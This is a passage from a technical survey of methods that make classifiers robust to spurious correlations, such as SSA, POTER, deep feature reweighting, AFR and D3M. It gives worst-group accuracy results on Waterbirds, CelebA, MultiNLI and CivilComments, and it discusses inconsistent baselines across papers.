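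*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the first model with one that predicts the cue itself, so the method, SSA, doesn't rely on a model's errors to find the exceptions. The cue predictor is trained on validation examples whose groups are known and on its own high-confidence predictions for training examples. Group DRO then trains the final model using the predicted groups.

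A single confidence threshold for all groups would favour large groups. In a test on CelebA with only eight labelled blond men, blond men made up 0.68% of the guesses that passed the threshold. SSA instead adjusts the threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally. This raised the share of blond men to 29.5% and the predictor's accuracy on them from 67.8% to 75.7%.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Nam and colleagues report. They ran SSA and Group DRO themselves and took most of the other figures from earlier papers.

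| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO, all groups labelled | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

SSA matches Group DRO even though it has no group labels for the training data. The other methods in the table that lack those labels had the same labelled validation set but used it only to choose settings. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) used an even simpler approach, training a cue predictor on the validation data alone and applying Group DRO to its predictions. The predictor identified the background in Waterbirds with 94.8% accuracy, and the final model had a worst-group accuracy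 of 88.2%. A developer who has group labels for a validation set should therefore probably train on them.

### When errors do not reveal the shortcut

Methods that rely on a first model's errors assume that it learns the shortcut before the core feature, and that its errors result mainly from the shortcut. Wang and colleagues give conditions under which this works. They measure how much closer an example lies to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, in the network's internal representation. Call this the example's margin. They assume that, once the sign is flipped for one of the two classes, every example's representation has the form

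$$u + Qv + \xi$$

where *u* comes from the core feature, *v* from the shortcut and ξ from everything else. *Q* is +1 if the shortcut points to the correct label and −1 if it does not. On average, the margin is then lower for exceptions than for other examples by $2\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$, where β reflects how strongly the classifier relies on the shortcut. If ξ never shifts a margin by as much as half that gap, every exception has a lower margin than every other example. If the model has barely learned the shortcut, or if examples differ greatly in difficulty for other reasons, the two kinds overlap.

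ProME splits the training data at the median margin. When exceptions are rare, the lower half consists mostly of other examples, even if the margin separates the two perfectly. In Waterbirds, all 240 exceptions would then fall in the lower half but make up only 10% of it.

Many MultiNLI examples are simply hard, so the worst group made up only 2.2% of JTT's error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points but lowered average accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%. Bao and Barzilay point out that a model with too little capacity makes training errors unrelated to a shortcut.

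The errors also need to come from a model that still relies on the shortcut. Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set during the second stage with the second model's own errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs but 77.1% when they updated it every 10. This is probably because, as the second model learns to ignore the background, its remaining errors are a less reliable guide to which images are exceptions.

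Wrong labels do more damage. Suppose the first model uses only the background, and 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. Its error set then contains 216 correctly labelled exceptions and about 456 mislabelled images whose background matches the bird, so two thirds of the upweighted images have the wrong label. Among landbirds on land, about 350 images have the wrong label and 3,148 the right one, so any λ above 9 gives the mislabelled images more total weight. With 30% of labels flipped, a λ of 2.4 is enough for this to happen.

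Bao and Barzilay's method, Learning to Split, looks for errors on unseen data instead. One network divides the dataset into a training part and a test part, and a second learns from the training part to predict the labels. The first network then revises the division, moving examples that the second classified correctly out of the test part. This repeats until the gap in accuracy between the parts stops growing. The two parts must have a similar mix of labels, and the training part must keep about three quarters of the data. A model that is too weak does badly on both parts, so it creates no large gap.

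Group DRO then uses the two parts in place of the two values of the cue. With no group labels in training or validation, this gave 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 64.8% for ERM. Mislabelled examples remain a problem because the first network can create a large gap by putting them all in the test part. The method also cannot find a shortcut that has no exceptions in the data, and a person still has to judge whether the property that separates the parts is a shortcut.

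### Reweighting by optimal transport

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) introduces POTER, a method that does not use the first model's errors. POTER compares the training images with a reference set of validation images from the minority groups. It treats each set as a pile of sand and computes how to reshape one pile into the other with the least effort. The effort of moving a grain from one image to another is the squared distance between their features, which come from a pretrained network. The calculation runs separately for each class, so POTER compares an image labelled as a waterbird only with reference images of waterbirds.

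The solution assigns each training image a number $f_i$, called a dual potential, which tells how the total cost would change if that image had more sand. A low value means that the image resembles a part of the reference set that the training data covers poorly. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how much they vary. An image whose potential is lower by τ gets 2.7 times the weight. POTER then rescales the weights so that both classes count equally and caps the largest ones. If uniform weighting gives every image a weight of 1, the average on Waterbirds was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. For landbirds, it was 6.32 on water and 0.31 on land.

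A method based on errors treats a landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" as an exception. POTER gives this image a low weight because its features are far from those of real waterbirds. END uses the model's uncertainty to find and upweight images that are likely to lack the shortcut. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as the share of flipped training labels increases. Jo and colleagues took the figures for JTT and END from an earlier study.

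| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

With 30% of labels flipped, END is only 3.5 points behind POTER on Waterbirds and about level with it on CelebA (77.8% and 78.2%). POTER's clearer advantage over END is that it does not lose accuracy when the labels are clean. On CivilComments without added noise, however, POTER reaches 71.0%, below the 72.9% of the best competing method.

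When Jo and colleagues weighted images by their distance to the nearest reference images instead of using a transport plan, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. They explain that many training images can be close to the same few reference images, and a distance measure gives them all high weights. In a transport plan, those images have to share a limited amount of mass.

POTER needs a good reference set. The one for Waterbirds contains 599 exceptions, more than twice the 240 in the training set. A tenth of it was enough to reach 89.8%. In a variant without group labels, Jo and colleagues used the whole validation set as the reference and chose settings by average accuracy, which gave 89.3%. But someone who knew about the shortcut had split each kind of bird in the validation set evenly between backgrounds, so the variant still benefits from that knowledge.

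### Group labels in model selection

Developers usually still use group labels to choose settings such as λ and *T*. The table shows how much performance each method lost when Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Selected with group labels | Selected without | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
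| SUBY | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| RWY | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| RWG | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| SUBG | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Without group labels for model selection, JTT did worse than ERM. Liu and colleagues had already seen a similar drop on Waterbirds, where JTT fell from 86.7% to 62.5% and Learning from Failure from 78.0% to 44.1%. They found that selecting models by average accuracy typically favours weaker regularization and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting loses its effect.

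A small number of labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. SSA reached 87.1% with about 60. Labelling so few images takes little work, but the developer has to know which spurious feature to label.

### Why published baselines differ

For ERM on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%, Liu and colleagues report 72.6%, and Bao and Barzilay report 64.8%. The lowest figure comes from a model chosen without group labels, whereas the other two papers used group labels to tune ERM. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely, including batch sizes from 2 to 128 and up to 360 epochs of training. Their best ERM model used batches of four images and stopped after about 257 epochs.

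JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds is nearly the same in Liu and colleagues (86.7%) and Idrissi and colleagues (85.6%), but its lead over ERM shrinks from 14.1 points to 0.1. On CelebA, JTT goes from 33.9 points ahead of ERM to 4.1 points behind, although its results there varied widely between runs. RWY beat JTT by 2.1 points on average and needs no first model. Much of the gain first reported for JTT may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

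Reported results for other methods also vary between papers. Nam and colleagues list EIIL at 83.3% on CelebA, while Bao and Barzilay list it at 77.8%. Group DRO on Waterbirds ranges from 78.6% in a table by Park and colleagues to 91.4% in Liu and colleagues. Authors often copy such figures from earlier papers, so a weak baseline can stay in use for years. Jo and colleagues list ERM at 62.6% in a table that mixes published results, which puts POTER 28 points ahead. The lead would be about 5 points over the ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues.

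Wang and colleagues warn that their main comparison combines results from different protocols. ProME leads that comparison on Waterbirds with 93.1%, but part of that score comes from fitting a final layer to group-labelled validation data. With matched settings, taking the environments from the model being trained instead of a separate one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before that fitting. Afterwards, the two versions scored 90.6% and 90.3%, so the better environments no longer made much difference.

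### Which group labels each method needs

"Fitting" means learning weights, groups or a classifier from labelled validation examples. "Tuning" means choosing settings or deciding when to stop, as in each method's main published results.

| Method | Training data | Validation data: fitting | Validation data: tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, SUBY, RWY | No | No | Yes |
| SUBG, RWG, Group DRO | Yes | No | Yes |
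| JTT, Learning from Failure, EIIL | No | No | Yes |
| SSA, POTER, ProME | No | Yes | Yes |
| POTER without group labels | No | No, but needs a balanced validation set | No |
| Learning to Split with Group DRO | No | No | No |

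## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

The methods so far change how the whole network trains, but a smaller change may be enough. A network that classifies waterbirds by their background may also have learned to recognize the birds. In that case, a developer only has to change how much each kind of information counts in the final decision. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, does this by refitting the last layer on a small set of examples with groups of equal size.

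### How deep feature reweighting works

ResNet-50, the image classifier in most of these experiments, turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. Its last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. DFR replaces only these weights:

1. Train the network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
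3. Take held-out data with known groups, usually the validation set, and randomly subsample them to equal group sizes, as in SUBG.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these examples and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten sets of weights, each from a new random draw, and average them.

For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and features $z_i$, the logistic regression minimizes

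$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where *m* is the number of balanced examples, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier drops features it doesn't need. Waterbirds provides only about 500 balanced examples for 2,048 weights, and without the penalty worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging helps because each draw leaves out most of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single draw gave about 85%, while the average of three gave 88.6%.

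The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune. Once the features are stored, fitting the last layer takes minutes on a single GPU, even with 1.2 million images.

### Evidence that networks learn the core feature

DFR can work only if the frozen features contain information about the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training models on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each model on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

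| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match (no minority examples) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The model trained without exceptions to the bird-background correlation scored only 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the backgrounds were removed, almost as good as the model trained on birds alone. The class score for a full picture was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore outweigh the bird without erasing the model's information about the bird.

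Waterbirds is a favourable case because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DFR reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy using ImageNet features without any fine-tuning on Waterbirds. When the network started from random weights, ERM reached 6.9% and DFR 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn what distinguishes the birds. CelebA is much larger and gives better evidence that ordinary training teaches the core feature. For a network trained on CelebA from random weights, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, compared with 73.1% using ImageNet features alone.

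In the Dominoes datasets, the shortcut is far easier to learn than the core feature. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top, which is the shortcut, and a picture at the bottom that determines the label. Depending on the dataset, the bottom picture is a 7 or a 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights, with the top picture matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They then fitted a logistic regression to the features, using balanced data, to see how well it could predict the label.

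With a 95% or 99% match, retraining the last layer worked almost as well as training a network on images without the top digit. With a 100% match, the original networks relied entirely on the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The logistic regression still reached 99% on MNIST-MNIST and about 92% on MNIST-Fashion, but only about 61% on MNIST-CIFAR, where guessing would give 50%.

As a control, the researchers trained a network only on the top digits, so it never had to learn the core feature, and fitted the same kind of logistic regression to its features. The regression classified the bottom picture with 92.5% accuracy when it was a digit, 92.1% when it was a piece of clothing and 61.4% when it was a vehicle. When the shortcut was perfect, only the network trained on 7s and 9s had clearly better features than the control. The other two results could come from general-purpose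 features that happen to separate coats from dresses well and cars from trucks badly. When the shortcut failed in 1% of the training images, the features were better than the control's on all three datasets.

Colour is a similarly easy shortcut in ColorMNIST. When colour matched the class in 99.5% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 0% with ERM and 80.4% with DFR. With a 95% match, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.8% with ERM to 91.6% with DFR, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation.

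### Results on the benchmarks

The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues report on the four benchmarks. They took the Group DRO figures from earlier work.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR, last layer fitted on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| DFR, last layer fitted on reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
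| DFR, minority examples saved for the last layer | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The standard version of DFR, in the second row, performs about as well as Group DRO except on MultiNLI, although it uses no group labels for the training data. Average accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on three of the benchmarks and by 0.7 points on MultiNLI. The ERM baseline is again weaker than it could be, and compared with the carefully tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues, DFR leads by 7 to 9 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CivilComments figures here use sixteen overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities, so they cannot be compared with results for the two-way split.

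Part of the benefit comes from fitting the last layer on data that wasn't used to train the network. A network can fit its few minority training examples so closely that their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same groups. A last layer fitted on the training examples is then applied to new examples with different features. For the fourth row of the table, the researchers avoided this by training the network without the minority groups and using those groups only to fit the last layer. On CelebA, excluding the blond men from the network's training data in this way raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. On CivilComments, the network trained without minority groups had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, and DFR raised this to 66.5%.

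Retraining more of the network doesn't help. On CelebA, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 83.0% for retraining the last block of layers and 77.8% for retraining the whole network from scratch. On Waterbirds, retraining from scratch gave only 35.6%, because the balanced set is far too small to train a whole network.

DFR also benefits from discarding data instead of drawing minority examples more often. Retraining the last layer on CelebA's full validation set with group-balanced sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of only 67.7%, 20 points below DFR. This comparison also changed the training procedure and the penalty, but removing the penalty alone made a difference of only about 2 points.

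### What retraining cannot fix

No choice of last-layer weights can make up for poor features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether methods such as Group DRO produce better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after DFR, so these methods' gains come mostly from weighting the features better.

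The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with a model's ordinary test accuracy. With ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained image model, ERM followed by DFR reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

Texture is harder to correct. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by their texture, while people mostly go by shape. Shape bias is the share of a classifier's decisions that follow shape on images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on stylized images, in which an artistic style replaces the original texture. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the entire network on stylized images, which gave 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell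 from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining the last layer on both kinds of image kept accuracy at 74.5% but gave a shape bias of only 30.6%. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the increase in shape bias was smaller still, from 36% to 39.9%.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines why some shortcuts survive retraining by looking at individual features in a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign images contain a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. The researchers pasted patches into some malignant validation and test images to create the missing group.

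| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues use "worst group" for the group on which ERM was least accurate, malignant lesions without a patch. Accuracy on that group rose by 21 points with DFR. Worst-group accuracy usually means each model's lowest accuracy on any group. After DFR, the lowest is on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points.

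These figures give little evidence about whether the models used the patch as a shortcut. ERM did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, and only 12% of the training images are malignant, so class imbalance is a more likely cause of its errors. After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes. A classifier that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion would do worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. The new last layer may instead have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

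The stronger objection to DFR is based on maps of which image regions activate each feature. Some features responded only to the patch and others only to the lesion, so DFR could drop the patch features and keep the lesion features. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. DFR gives each feature a single weight, so it cannot keep such a feature's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. Le and colleagues base this on a few examples and warn that the maps may be inaccurate.

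The network may also lose information about the core feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore collected features from every layer. They fitted a linear classifier with a penalty that favours few features, kept the features with the largest weights, and then fitted a new classifier to those on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, another set of skin-lesion images, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, although the results varied by about 2 points between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, and the CelebA result is only 0.3 points above the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for plain DFR, so the evidence for using earlier layers is weak.

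### Why balanced data makes the difference

Retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that ERM did not give all training examples of a class nearly identical features, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. This contradicted their initial suspicion that the training features collapse and mostly reflect the majority group, while new examples keep varied features from which retraining could learn a fairer boundary between the classes.

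The researchers then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training data and the held-out data. They kept the total amount of data the same and included the held-out examples in the training data of the ERM models they used for comparison. Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only if the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered that accuracy if they were less balanced. Retraining on data with a given balance gave results similar to training the whole network with that balance, most closely on CivilComments. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were similar with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

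Retraining the last layer is therefore mainly a way to get the benefits of balancing with little compute. It is most useful when a developer can label groups in a few hundred held-out examples but not in the whole training set. More balance generally improves worst-group accuracy, but on MultiNLI that accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' earlier suggestion that full balancing overcorrects on that dataset.

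The way the last layer is fitted can also favour a shortcut. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, examined the common penalty on squared weights. They expressed it in terms of the directions in which the features vary:

$$\tau\sum_{j}\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features along direction *j*, $v_j$ measures how much that direction typically changes the score, and τ is the penalty's strength. If the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1, the penalty for using the background is 25 times smaller than the penalty for using the bird to get the same effect on the score.

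Whitening removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. It requires no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut. For a last layer fitted without group balancing, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening helps only if the shortcut lies along a high-variance direction, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that the negation-word shortcut in MultiNLI does not.

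### Variants that need fewer group labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the balanced set with weights based on the network's errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training data and refit its last layer on the other 20%. Each example in that 20% gets a weight proportional to

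$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, γ controls how strongly errors count, and $\beta_{y_i}$ makes up for differences in class size. With γ = 4.4, an example to which the network gives a probability of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one in the same class with a probability of 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

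AFR resembles JTT, but it finds errors on data that the network has not trained on, so training doesn't have to stop early to leave some errors to find. One weakness is that this data contains few exceptions. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set has only about 11 waterbirds on land. To limit overfitting to such a small group, AFR adds a penalty that keeps the new last layer close to the old one. At the time, AFR had the best published results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels, although Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to choose γ and the penalty's strength.

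*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes two further options. One is to balance the held-out data by class instead of by group. The other, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks held-out examples on which the trained network's predictions differ from those of an early-stopped version. Only these examples need class labels. SELF came close to DFR using no group labels for retraining and class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data.

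Hill and colleagues argue that AFR and class-balanced retraining work because they also bring the groups closer to balance. Part of the reported success of class-balanced retraining comes from how it was tested. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, which is already balanced between backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with class-balanced sampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse, so retraining had more accuracy to recover. It brought accuracy back to the level of the best class-balanced ERM model. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size, ERM did better than every form of class-balanced retraining. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR is probably the upper limit for last-layer methods that don't use group labels.

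## Removing the training examples that drive a shortcut

SUBG discards examples from the larger groups at random, although examples in the same group can affect a model very differently. For instance, a network can learn something about mallards from a picture in which a mallard fills the frame in front of a lake, but it learns mostly about lakes if the mallard is only a speck. Data attribution estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions, so a developer can remove only the harmful ones.

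### Influence functions

How would a prediction change if a given training example were absent? The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every image in Waterbirds would take 4,795 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer from a single trained model, using a technique from robust statistics. If a model with parameters $\hat\theta$ minimizes the average loss over *n* examples, removing example *z* changes the loss on a test example by approximately

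$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the rate at which the loss on one example changes with each parameter. The Hessian *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A training example *z* is helpful for a test example if removing *z* is estimated to increase the test loss, and harmful if the estimated change is negative. For a test image of a waterbird on land, the harmful examples are likely to include pictures that strengthen the link between water and waterbirds.

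The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, this constraint is weak, so removing one example can change the parameters a lot.

Koh and Liang's influence function formula estimates how removing a training example would change a model, assuming a strictly convex loss that training has fully minimized. On images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining a logistic regression. They are less reliable for neural networks, which violate both assumptions.

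### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measure the effects by experiment instead. They train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on one test example *z*, and fit a linear regression that predicts this output from the subset *D*:

$$\hat f_z(D) = \tau_0(z) + \sum_{i\in D} \tau_i(z)$$

The output is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The coefficient $\tau_i(z)$ estimates how much the margin rises when training example *i* is included. The regression penalizes the coefficients' absolute values because most predictions depend on only a few training examples.

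Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Predicted and actual outputs had a correlation above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made the prediction wrong. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so all 300,000 took about 59 GPU-days, and larger networks would take far longer.

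Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate these coefficients with far fewer models:

1. Train a network and compute the gradient of the margin for every example.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from millions of numbers to a manageable list, *g*, while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.
3. Treat the network as a linear model whose inputs are these shortened gradients, and compute the coefficients.
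4. Average the results over several networks trained on different random subsets.

For a single network, the coefficient is

$$\tau_i(z) = g(z)^\top \Big(\sum_j g_j g_j^\top\Big)^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training example *i*. As in an influence function, an inverse matrix stands between two gradients. The last factor reduces the coefficients of examples that the network already fits well. All else being equal, an example with a probability of 0.99 has a tenth of the coefficient of one with 0.9.

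TRAK can predict a model's outputs as accurately as datamodels can, at 100 to 1,000 times the speed. Standard influence functions did much worse in the same tests.

### How D3M chooses examples to remove

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK coefficients to find the training examples that lower worst-group accuracy. D3M needs group labels only for the validation set:

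1. For each training example *i*, average its coefficients over the validation examples in each group *g*, which gives $\tau_i(g)$.
2. Combine these averages into one score, with more weight on groups where the original model has a higher loss $\ell_g$.
3. Remove every training example with a negative score and retrain with ERM.

The score is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\beta \ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\beta \ell_g}}$$

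where β, which Jain and colleagues leave at 1, controls how strongly the score favours groups with a high loss.

Suppose the validation set has two groups of birds, with a loss of 0.2 where the background matches the bird and 1.6 where it doesn't. With β = 1, the groups get weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows invented coefficients for four training examples.

| Training example | Effect where background matches | Effect where background misleads | Score |
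|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.38 |
| Waterbird on water, clearly visible | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.14 |
| Waterbird on water, barely visible | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.16 |
| Landbird on land, partly hidden | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.02 |

D3M removes only the third example. It keeps the other waterbird on water, although both belong to the same group. The fourth example slightly harms the worse group but helps the other group enough that D3M keeps it. With β = 0, the two groups would count equally and D3M would keep all four examples. With a very large β, only the worse group would count, and D3M would remove the third and fourth examples.

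### Results of D3M

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on three of the usual benchmarks and on CelebA-Age, where the label is whether a person is young or old and the cue is gender. They sampled the CelebA-Age training set so that young women and old men outnumber old women and young men four to one. CelebA-Blond is the usual hair-colour task. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
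|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| RWG | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| SUBG | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

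D3M is close to the best method on every dataset. DFR leads on Waterbirds, where it can train directly on the validation set's 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. D3M also raises the average of the groups' accuracies on all four datasets, by 8 points on Waterbirds and by less than 1 on MultiNLI.

However, the baselines are weak. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 23 points lower than Liu and colleagues reported, and Group DRO also scored well below its results in other studies. D3M beats Idrissi and colleagues' carefully tuned ERM models by about 10 points on CelebA-Blond and 8 on MultiNLI, but by less than 2 on Waterbirds. This comparison is rough because Jain and colleagues used a smaller image network.

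D3M's clearest advantage is that it discards less data than balancing, which removes 30,000 of the 50,000 images in CelebA-Age. Jain and colleagues say that D3M improves on balancing while removing 2.4 times fewer examples. That would be about 12,500, but elsewhere they give the number as 10,000. The difference may be because removing every example with a negative score removes slightly more than the best number.

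Many of the images with the most negative scores seem to have wrong labels, such as people with platinum blond hair marked as grey-haired. JTT tends to upweight mislabelled images rather than remove them. Young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows also had low average scores. Removing all images in the five subpopulations with the lowest average scores raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, less than D3M achieved by choosing individual images.

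### Finding groups without labels

AUTO-D3M replaces the validation group labels with groups it infers from the coefficients. It assumes that predictions for an important subpopulation depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest of the class. In Waterbirds, for instance, a training image that helps the model recognize waterbirds on water may make it worse at recognizing waterbirds on land.

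For each class, AUTO-D3M finds the first principal component of the validation examples' coefficient vectors, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most. It then splits the class by how far each vector lies along that direction. The threshold puts 35% of the validation examples in the group where the model does worse. The rest is the same as in D3M.

AUTO-D3M reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% on CelebA-Age, 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, 81.0% on Waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues looked through the components by hand and picked the one that separated pairs with negation words from pairs without them. The Waterbirds validation set was already balanced between backgrounds, as it was for POTER.

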